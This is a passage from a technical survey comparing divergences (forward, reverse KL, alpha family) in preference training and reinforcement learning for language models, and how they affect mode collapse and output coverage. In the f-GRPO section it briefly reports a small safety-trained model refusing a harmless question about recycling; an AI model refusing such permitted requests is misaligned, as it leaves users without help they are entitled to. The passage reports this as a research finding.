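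Kruszewski and colleagues estimated $Z$ from the same four attempts that they trained on. One value of $P/\pi$ can't exceed four times the average of four such values, so the estimated $\rho$ can't exceed 4, and the weight can't exceed 3. The cap of 10 should therefore never take effect as long as the sampling and training probabilities agree. Yet they report that training without the cap is unstable at $\alpha$ of about 0.5 or more. Whether or not the cap took effect, their forward-KL runs used much smaller weights than the exact formula gives. For a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time, a correct proof should start with a weight of 99. Estimating $Z$ in advance from 128 samples gave no clear improvement.

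These results all come from one task and one base model. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether high $\alpha$ preserves coverage because of where training ends or the path it takes. They suggest testing this by starting near forward KL and moving toward reverse KL during training.

### A schedule for α

APO uses a schedule of this kind, although its target changes. It is a different method from AlphaPO and from Wang and colleagues' f-DPO. For each prompt, APO samples eight answers from the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The target over these answers is proportional to $e^{A_i/\beta_r}$, where $A_i$ is the standardized reward of answer $i$. Training fits a distribution proportional to $(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})^{1/\tau}$ to this target. A perfect fit would make the new policy's probabilities on those answers proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{\tau A_i/\beta_r}$.

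If half of the answers are correct, one perfect fit with Wang's settings ($\tau=0.8$ and $\beta_r=1$) multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. The next step starts from the updated policy and multiplies them again. Nothing pulls the policy back to the original model, so the long-run result is not a fit to any fixed $\pi^*$.

The schedule is

$$\alpha_t=0.9-0.55\,c_t\,p_t.$$

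Here $c_t$ measures confidence and is 1 when the policy puts all its probability on one of the eight answers, while $p_t$ measures recent improvement in reward and is 0 when there is none. Because the two are multiplied, $\alpha$ falls toward 0.35 only if the policy is both confident and improving. If a confident policy stops improving, the objective moves back toward forward KL. Wang found that values of $\alpha$ below about 0.3 consistently collapsed the entropy without a clear gain in reward. An alternative rule picks the $\alpha$ at which the weights are spread as evenly as if four of the eight answers had equal weight and the rest had none.

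On Qwen3-1.7B, trained on competition mathematics of medium difficulty, the schedule made no visible difference. Both adaptive rules, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.6, a forward-KL version of the same method and GSPO (a variant of GRPO that works on whole sequences) all finished with an average reward of about 0.6 to 0.7. In the abstract, Wang also claims parity with GRPO, but the experiment didn't include it. Wang plotted only training reward, so the question about coverage that Kruszewski and colleagues raised is still open.

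### Estimating the divergence from preference data

f-DPG needs fresh samples and a target it can evaluate. EXO, the method that Ji and colleagues proposed after arguing that DPO corresponds to forward KL, estimates the reverse KL from responses that the reference policy has already written. It compares the same two distributions over $K$ responses as multi-response DPO, but its loss is the KL from the policy's distribution to the reward-based one. As $K$ grows, its gradient approaches that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$, so supervised training moves the policy in the direction that RLHF would.

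If there are only pairs and no reward model, $K$ is 2 and the label has to stand in for the reward distribution. A label of exactly 1 and 0 would make the KL infinite, so Ji and colleagues soften it to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $q=\sigma(d)$ again the predicted chance that the winner wins, the loss is

$$q\log\frac{q}{1-\varepsilon}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}.$$

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, extend this to any f-divergence:

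$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

EXO is $\alpha=0$, and DPO is $\alpha=1$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. (Their $\alpha$ matches the one used here, but they call the DPO end "reverse KL".)

Han and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough model, the divergence they start from has the same optimum for every $f$. That guarantee does not survive the switch to softened labels. Suppose a share $P$ of labelers prefers $y_1$, and average the loss over their individual verdicts. At $\alpha=0$ the best reward gap is

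$$d=(2P-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which rises in a straight line with $P$, as it does in IPO, instead of following the log-odds. For a 70:30 preference and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the optimal predictions are:

| $\alpha$ | Predicted share preferring $y_1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 70% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% |
| 0 (EXO) | 94% |

So on pairwise data, lowering $\alpha$ also changes the target by exaggerating moderate preferences, much as lowering $\beta$ would. The BPO family of losses avoids this.

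Ji and colleagues report large gains for EXO. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4 as judge, EXO trained on pairs beat the starting model 83% of the time, against 57% for DPO. Some of this difference could come from the exaggerated gaps, since both methods used the same $\beta$. The runs with reward-model scores are better evidence, because those scores supply graded labels. In those runs, EXO won 88.5% of the time, PPO 77% and multi-response DPO 70%.

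Han and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Anthropic's dialogue data with the same Pythia model and found the best results at 0.1, close to EXO. Win rates changed smoothly with $\alpha$, and the best divergence beat the DPO end of the range by more than 20 points. Jeffrey's divergence, the sum of the two KLs, was also competitive. Against the starting model, the win rates were 80.5% for f-PO, 73% for EXO and 58% for DPO. With a reward model on the summarization task, they report 87.5% for f-PO and 84.5% for EXO, but Ji and colleagues' own table gives EXO 88.5%, which would put it ahead of f-PO.

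For the larger benchmarks, Han and colleagues replaced DPO's implicit reward with SimPO's, which has no reference policy, so these runs were no longer fitting $\pi^*$. They report results for the best of several values of $\alpha$. In four setups, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than SimPO's. On Arena-Hard, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +4.8 points.

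#### The same argument for image generators

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation of DPO to these models, minimizes an upper bound on a forward KL. In their view, this mass-covering fit blurs the images. Their method, DMPO, applies EXO's pairwise loss to each denoising step.

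Moving from the whole denoising path to single steps requires the loss to be convex in the reward gap $d$. Li and colleagues show that it is convex between $d=0$, where training starts, and the optimum. It is not convex for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, and its slope is also small for those pairs. The slope is $q(1-q)$ times the distance from the optimal gap. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a pair misranked by $d=-5$, the slope has magnitude 0.08, compared with 0.99 for DPO. At $d=0$, the magnitude is 1.7, compared with 0.5 for DPO. A reverse KL on pairs therefore provides little training signal from badly misranked pairs.

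DMPO got the best PickScore, an automatic estimate of which image people would choose, on every base model and test set that Li and colleagues tried, and it also did well with human judges. High scores for individual images are consistent with the case for reverse KL, but they give little information about how much of the target the model covers. Li and colleagues do, however, also claim a gain in diversity.

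### f-GRPO: a divergence between good and bad responses

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, use f-divergences for something else, despite the similar name. They do not measure the policy's distance from a target. They take the responses that score above the current policy's average and those that score below it, treat them as two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, and train the policy to tell them apart. The method relies on the identity

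$$D_f(p_+,p_-)=\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[f^*(T)],$$

where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$ and $T$ can be any scoring function in the range where $f^*$ is finite. Haldar and colleagues build $T$ from the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so raising the score of good responses also makes them more likely.

No response is both above and below average, so the two distributions never overlap, and the divergence between them is at its maximum for every policy. The choice of $f$ affects only how strongly training updates the policy. With the recommended link functions, each idealized round leaves probability only on above-average responses, and repeated rounds end at the maximum reward for every $f$. If rewards are 0 or 1, the formula for one round, taken as a limit, gives the original model restricted to correct answers, which is α-DPG's target.

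Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. f-GRPO usually beat GRPO by a small margin. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the LIMR problems, the best version used Pearson chi-squared and improved the five test scores by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The best divergence varied with the data. Jensen–Shannon was best or tied for best in four of the six combinations of model and training set, while the KL version ranked below plain GRPO in two. All scores are pass@1, so they don't measure whether the correct answers kept their original proportions.

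For safety training, where a learned reward model replaced the checker, plain GRPO did badly, and one small model refused a harmless question about recycling. To address this, Haldar and colleagues propose f-HAL, which mixes f-GRPO with a loss on fixed preference data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the combined score for safety and usefulness was 38.2 for GRPO, between 37.0 and 54.6 for f-GRPO depending on the divergence, and up to 66.3 for f-HAL. Training on the preference data alone reached 66.1, and on the smaller model it scored higher than f-HAL, 57.1 to 55.4.

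## When concentration or coverage appears

Language models usually give less varied answers after preference training or reinforcement learning. On mathematics and coding problems, a common sign of this is that accuracy on a single attempt rises while pass@k, the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts, stalls or drops below the original model's. Many researchers blame reverse KL, while others blame the target distribution or the way gradient updates redistribute probability.

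These explanations predict different results for an experiment that changes only the fitting divergence:

| Cause of the loss | Effect of changing only the fitting divergence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The target is concentrated | None | A different reward, reference or regularizer |
| The model is too limited to match a broad target | Forward KL covers more, however long training runs | A more flexible model |
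| Training stops early or never samples some responses | A difference that depends on the starting policy and shrinks with more training | Longer training, better sampling |

Experiments that swap the regularizer are harder to interpret, since they usually change the target too. But if rewards are only 0 or 1, correct answers keep their original proportions to each other under any f-divergence, and their total probability never falls. A model that matched its target would so have pass@k at least as high as the original model's on every training problem, for every $k$. If pass@k falls on those problems, the model has not matched its target. On new problems, a drop can also come from how training generalizes.

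### The case against reverse KL

*The Choice of Divergence* details the common account that reverse KL narrows the policy because it is mode-seeking, and that training with no penalty doesn't prevent narrowing either. The proposed method, DPH-RL, uses a mass-covering divergence to keep training the model on solutions it could already produce. Before training, the original model answers each problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for the Qwen model) form an easy set, and the rest form a hard set. On hard problems, the model trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty. On easy problems, it trains only on a loss that measures its divergence from the original model on stored correct answers.

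The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries using the BIRD dataset. They tested it on BIRD, a similar dataset called Spider, and mathematics, which they had not trained it on. The reverse-KL run adds a reverse-KL penalty to DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping and no KL penalty.

| Method | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
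|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Adding the reverse-KL penalty to DAPO raised coverage on both query datasets and lowered it only on mathematics. On BIRD, DAPO with the penalty did as well as DPH-RL with forward KL. DPH-RL was clearly better on Spider and mathematics, where it preserved skills that the other methods weakened.

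That advantage need not come from the divergence. The reverse-KL run computed its penalty on the policy's own answers to all the training problems, while DPH-RL used stored correct answers from the original model, and only for easy problems. With forward KL, DPH-RL's penalty amounts to supervised learning on those stored answers, which an appendix to the paper equates with experience replay. The choice of problems also matters a lot. Applying the Jensen–Shannon loss to every problem, not just the easy ones, raised pass@16 on BIRD from 72.4% to 76.6%, above the original model, but lowered single-answer accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%.

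The label "reverse KL" is also doubtful here. The baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation, and if it differentiates the penalty in the usual way, it accidentally uses the gradient of the forward KL, an effect Tang and Munos identified.

Training doesn't always reduce coverage. After training on mathematics, Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.7% with DPH-RL's Jensen–Shannon version.

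*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes collapse to reverse KL, but its derivation implies that the target distribution is the cause. The derivation starts from the fact that maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus of strength $T$ minimizes the reverse KL to a target proportional to $e^{r/T}$. GRPO has no such bonus, so the paper takes $T$ to zero, where the target puts all its probability on the single best response. Fitting this target by forward KL would produce the same collapse, because the target has only one mode.

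Their method, DMPO, is unrelated to the image-generation method of the same name. For each group of sampled responses, it builds a target proportional to $e^{r/T}$ and a second distribution proportional to each response's geometric mean token probability. It then adds the squared difference between the two to GRPO's loss. Li and colleagues present this added term as an approximation to forward KL, which they avoided because its gradient can become very large.

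The results don't show the effect of the divergence alone, because DMPO also replaces the collapsed target with a nearly flat one. Rewards in the main experiments run from 0 to about 1.1, and the best values of $T$ were around 1, so the best response in a group gets only about three times the share of the worst. DMPO also uses per-token averages, so if two 200-token responses differ in reward by 0.4, an exact fit at $T=1$ would make the better one $e^{80}$, or about $5\times10^{34}$, times as likely. This is far from the paper's claim that a perfect fit samples responses in proportion to $e^{r/T}$.

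DMPO found better solutions than GRPO to optimization problems such as finding short tours through a set of cities. On a score that compares each solution with a good solver's, DMPO reached 43.9% against GRPO's 40.1% on text problems, and 43.1% against 38.4% on visual ones. But the score doesn't measure how many different solutions a model can find. Entropy, the more direct measure of diversity, was lower for DMPO than for GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign of confident reasoning.

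### What a flexible model does under either KL

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the textbook account by fitting two kinds of model to a distribution with two peaks. The first, a single Gaussian, behaved as the account predicts. The second, a categorical distribution with a separate probability for every point, reproduced both peaks within 400 training steps, whichever direction of KL they minimized.

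They conclude that a flexible model loses diversity because its target is concentrated, as the ratio rule implies for graded rewards and a small $\beta$. The original paper said that coverage depends mainly on $\beta$ and on the scales of the reward and the reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. The 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, says instead that the regularizer determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimizes. This fits the mathematics better, since a forward-KL penalty has a different target from a reverse-KL penalty.

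Forward and reverse KL can have the same optimum but approach it at different speeds. Suppose the target splits 50:50 between two responses, and the policy's probability for one of them has fallen to one in a million. If each response has its own adjustable score (a logit), forward KL initially raises that response's score at a rate of 0.5. Reverse KL initially raises it at a rate of 0.000014, about 36,000 times slower. GX-Chen and colleagues' toy experiments with rewards started from a uniform policy, so they did not test this kind of recovery.

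Forward KL has this advantage only if the training data includes the lost response, and the policy's own samples rarely include it. DPH-RL avoids this problem by using stored answers, which may explain much of its success.

### MARA: editing the reward to flatten the target

If the target is at fault, the obvious fix is to choose a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a small change to the reward, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). For each batch of responses:

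1. Set a threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$.
3. Leave the rewards of all responses below the threshold unchanged.
4. Give each good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The bonus exactly offsets a good response's lower reference probability. In the reverse-KL target, its weight becomes

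$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

which is the same for every good response.

Suppose the reference gives one correct answer a probability of 15%, another 1%, and wrong answers the rest. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and $\beta=0.1$, the ordinary target gives the two correct answers 94% and 6%. MARA raises the rare answer's reward to 1.27, and the target then splits 50:50 between them. At $\beta=0.001$, the reward needs to rise by only 0.0027 to get the same split.

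This cancellation is specific to reverse KL. With a forward-KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, the same bonus overshoots, giving the rare answer a probability of 88% and the common one 5.5%. A second version of the algorithm also replaces each good response's reference probability with the anchor's, which makes the good responses equally likely under forward KL too. In GX-Chen and colleagues' toy runs, MARA evened out the peaks under both penalties.

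Giving every good response equal probability is a questionable goal for long text. Far more correct answers are long and rambling than short and clear, so a uniform distribution would mostly produce rambling ones. To avoid this, MARA relies on training stopping well before the distribution becomes uniform, or on a reward model that scores rambling answers lower.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a simple task in which Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only "1" or only "2". With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often and still learned the format.

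For open-ended chat, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and tested it with a different one. They built MARA on RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method:

| Method | Training reward | Test reward | N-gram variety | Semantic variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
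| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best test rewards, and its forward-KL version produced the largest number of distinct answers, although the standard errors on that count are about 0.25. Semantic variety fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

In the third test, on drug discovery, a model proposes molecules that should bind to a target protein and be possible to synthesize. MARA found slightly more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, a standard method, with 6,834 against 6,569 on one task and 5,635 against 5,433 on the other. The two methods' molecules had about the same broad structural variety.

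### Collapse that the target does not explain

Some of the runs with ones and twos are hard to reconcile with GX-Chen and colleagues' account. Both answers earn the same reward, so the ordinary target keeps the original model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", which the original model favours, but some settled on "2", which no target with equal rewards would favour. These policies had moved past their target or away from it.

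An experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* has the same feature. The researchers built a model that answered database questions in five styles, trained it further, and drew 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers had the same style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix. With 0/1 rewards, the target only shifts the mix according to how often each style succeeds. If two equally common styles are right 60% and 50% of the time, a small $\beta$ makes the split about 55:45, so the target alone doesn't explain a near-total collapse into one style.

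Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find one in the learning dynamics. They consider a policy with a separate logit for each final outcome. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Under exact gradient ascent on expected reward,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

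If two outcomes have equal positive advantages, the more common one gains probability faster just because the policy samples it more often. Its lead grows, which makes it gain faster still.

A small case shows how strong this feedback is. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30%, another 10% and a single wrong answer 60%. Let $s$ be the total probability of a correct answer, and $m$ the gap between the two correct answers' shares of $s$. The equations for the logits then imply that

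$$\frac{m^3}{(1-m^2)^2}\;\propto\;\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

As accuracy improves, the correct answers become steadily less balanced:

| Accuracy | More common answer's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 75% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98.7% |

So training can remove most of the variety in a model's output even though both answers are equally good and the gradient is exact. Random sampling adds to this loss and can explain how a run ends on the answer that started out less likely.

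The proof by Sinha and colleagues covers only unpenalized reward, so they go too far in calling this collapse inevitable whatever the regularization or algorithm. A KL penalty pulls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities back toward the reference's, although a weak penalty does so very slowly. In the example at 99% accuracy and $\beta=0.001$, the pull is more than 40 times weaker than the drift. The algorithm also matters. Natural-gradient methods, which measure a step by how much it changes the distribution, change each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage alone, so equally good answers keep their ratio.

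Their clearest experiment separates the effect of the target distribution from that of the training path. An agent moves across a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards. There are 35 routes to the first goal and 7 to the second. They trained the agent using GRPO with an entropy bonus. If the bonus rewards variety over whole routes, the target distribution makes all routes to the goals equally likely, so 83% of successful runs should end at the first goal and 17% at the second. The agent found both goals early in training, but later nearly all its runs ended at the first.

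### Dividing the reward by its frequency

To remove the feedback, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, a correction they call inverse probability scaling. The logits then change at a rate of

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$. The policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward, so the correction changes the target as well as the dynamics.

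That target depends on the absolute level of the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward flattens it. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so developers would have to choose one before using this method. Mediocre outcomes can also take most of the probability if there are many of them. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the best gets about 1% of the probability.

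IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. With 16 samples, a correct outcome gets a scaled reward of 1.33 if it appears 12 times and 4 if it appears 4 times. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and all of them are known. The table gives the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found. FlowRL, the other baseline, fits a reward-based target by reverse KL.

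| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

Coverage increases substantially with no change to the KL penalty, but these results can't show whether the new target or the new dynamics caused the increase.

The method depends on recognizing repeated outcomes. If all 16 responses in a group are different, as long free-form answers usually are, each has a frequency of 1/16. The correction then multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's standardization cancels that factor. This could also happen in the molecule experiments, since most molecules in a batch may be unique. Those experiments had no plain GRPO baseline for comparison.

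The baseline they did use, REINVENT, looks weak. It found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations on the more restrictive molecule task. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it found 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations on a task with the same name and reward threshold.

### When a single strategy takes over

Losing variety may eventually reduce accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study runs in which accuracy improves for a long time and then drops abruptly. They group two responses into the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react similarly to other updates. On MATH-500, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods.

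In their theory, under assumptions about learning rate and response length, GRPO and similar methods concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also argue that high accuracy across many problems requires many usable strategies, so accuracy collapses once training has removed too many. As an early warning, they measure how closely the gradients of the sampled responses align. This alignment rose before accuracy fell.

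They also prove that no KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength can always prevent concentration. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. The argument is the same as for small $\beta$, with strategies in place of responses.

Treating each strategy as a single choice, with its success rate as the reward, can overstate the problem. Suppose two strategies start out equally common and succeed 60% and 50% of the time, so their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$, this substitution would make the better strategy $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. The actual target is based on the rewards of individual responses, and it makes the better strategy only 1.2 times as likely.

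The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, works without changing the divergence from the reference. Another language model writes four hints for each training problem, each suggesting a different method. A balancing term compares how much the log-probability of correct answers has grown under each hint, and holds back the methods for which it is growing fastest. The model gets no hints at test time. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO. With the hints but no balancing term, it scored 43.3%, the same as with GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead over the best baseline grew to 32.6 points.

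### Changing only the target: H-DPO

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, make the target sharper or flatter without changing the rest of DPO. They split the reverse KL into two parts, the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$ and its cross-entropy with the reference, and give the entropy an adjustable weight $h$. (They call the weight $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with the power family.) The objective becomes

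$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]+h\beta H(\pi),$$

and its target is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/h}\,e^{r(y)/(h\beta)}=\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]^{1/h}.$$

This is the ordinary DPO target raised to the power $1/h$, which is like sampling whole responses at temperature $h$. Setting $h$ above 1 is the same as adding an entropy bonus. Unlike changing $\beta$ or the f-divergence, changing $h$ also changes the ratio between equally rewarded answers. A ratio of 15 to 1 becomes about 30 to 1 at $h=0.8$ and 9.6 to 1 at $h=1.2$.

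The implementation is a one-word change to DPO's code, which multiplies the policy's log-probabilities by $h\beta$ instead of $\beta$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(h\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Omura and colleagues, who wanted sharper models, show that a single Gaussian fitted to a two-peaked distribution by reverse KL can spread across both peaks, and that with $h=0.6$ it concentrates on one. So reverse KL isn't always mode-seeking, even in the setting that the term comes from.

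They trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with several values of $h$. Entropy and distinct-2 come from sampling at temperature 1:

| $h$ | Entropy | Distinct-2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.690 | – | – |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.652 | – | – |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.633 | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.611 | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.590 | 28.8% | 29.6% |
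| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.574 | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Variety followed the target at every step, although the data and the pairwise logistic loss stayed the same. This is good evidence that the target affects trained models and not just ideal ones. The accuracy gains are small, and on GSM8K they are about the same size as the variation among the three runs at each setting.

A sharper target can come with better coverage. On GSM8K, models with lower $h$ had better pass@k overall, partly because they tolerated higher sampling temperatures. With $h=0.8$, the best temperature for many attempts was 1, while DPO usually did best at 0.5. On HumanEval, the flatter setting of $h=1.1$ did best with more than 100 attempts.

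### Changing only the divergence

The DPH-RL experiments include a comparison of this kind. On easy problems, the model's only loss is its divergence from the original model, so the original model is the target whichever divergence the researchers use. Training also starts from that model, so the policy can certainly represent it. The researchers varied $\alpha$ and kept the weight of the loss at 0.01:

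| $\alpha$ | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Pull on an abandoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 80.1% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 0.49 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 1 |

Coverage rises steadily toward forward KL, with almost no loss of single-answer accuracy. A possible explanation is in the last column, which is derived from the gradient and shows how strongly the loss raises the log-probability of a stored answer that has become 100 times less likely than it was originally. Training on hard problems moves the shared weights away from the original model, and forward KL counteracts this most strongly for the answers whose probability has fallen furthest.

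A larger loss weight also strengthens the pull. With Jensen–Shannon, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 lifted pass@16 on BIRD from 68.1% to 72.4%, a larger change than varying $\alpha$ across its whole range produced. A lower $\alpha$ with a suitably larger weight might therefore preserve as much as a higher one. α-DPG, which also keeps its target fixed, tended to cover more problems at high $\alpha$ too.

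Huang and colleagues found no such pattern when they added KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties to GRPO. Each penalty performed better on some combinations of model and benchmark, and runs with both eventually collapsed.

The explanation with the least evidence is that the model is too inflexible to cover the target. Go and colleagues' test, which used a target the model could represent exactly, counts against this explanation, and none of the experiments here measures how much coverage a model loses through limited flexibility.

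## Whether the policy reproduces human preference proportions

A model can cover every good response and still produce them in proportions that don't match human preferences. Developers who want to match "the distribution of human preferences" have to define it, since the phrase can mean how often people would choose each response from a full list, how often each response wins in pairwise comparisons, or how views are spread across a population.

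### Choice shares, win rates and views

Suppose someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Response A argues for the ban, C argues against it, and B sets out both sides. In the population, 45% support the ban and rank the responses A, B, C. Another 35% oppose it and rank them C, B, A. The remaining 20% also oppose it but like the balanced response best, so they rank them B, C, A.

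Views on the ban split 45:55. Response A gets 45% of first choices, B gets 20% and C gets 35%. B has the fewest first choices but wins both of its pairwise comparisons, 55:45 against A and 65:35 against C.

Preference data usually record only pairs. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B's reward $\log 1.5$ above the other two, which tie. The table compares the results:

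| | A (for) | B (balanced) | C (against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice share | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Average win rate against the other two | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Preference-matching policy for the fitted rewards | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| DPO target, uniform reference, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.7% | 96.6% | 1.7% |

Preference matching, as defined by the Plackett–Luce formula, reproduces choice shares only if people's choices follow that formula. Here they don't, and the matching policy gives B more than twice its share of first choices. Many people may still be happy with that, since B is everyone's first or second choice.

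### Preference matching as an entropy bonus

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Jiancong Xiao and colleagues worked out which regularizer would make a policy preference matching. They add a term $R$ to each response's reward that depends only on the probability the policy gives that response, and maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)+R(\pi(y))\big].$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, the optimum satisfies

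$$r(y)+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=\lambda.$$

A matching policy is proportional to $e^{r}$, so its rewards are $r(y)=\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives the preference matching differential equation,

$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac1\pi=0.$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating twice solves it:

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

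The constants don't affect the optimum, because $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's score and $C_2/\pi$ contributes $C_2$ for each possible response. Averaged under the policy, the remaining term $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the matching objective is expected reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Ordinary RLHF has this form only if the reference is uniform and $\beta=1$.

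Both the log and the weight come from the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues also derive a regularizer for people who choose in proportion to some other increasing function $g(r)$. Their formula works if the values of $g(r)$ sum to 1 for each prompt. The exponential doesn't need to meet this condition, because the log turns the sum into a constant that drops out.

### A 70:30 preference under three links

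Suppose people prefer A to B by 70:30. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$. The target probabilities of A and B follow from the power-law formula:

| Reference (A:B) | $\beta$ | $\alpha=1$ (forward KL) | $\alpha=0$ (reverse KL) | $\alpha=-1$ (chi-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1 | 68:32 | 70:30 | 71:29 |
| 50:50 | 0.1 | 94:6 | 99.98:0.02 | 100:0 |
| 90:10 | 1 | 94:6 | 95:5 | 98:2 |
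| 10:90 | 1 | 27:73 | 21:79 | 18:82 |

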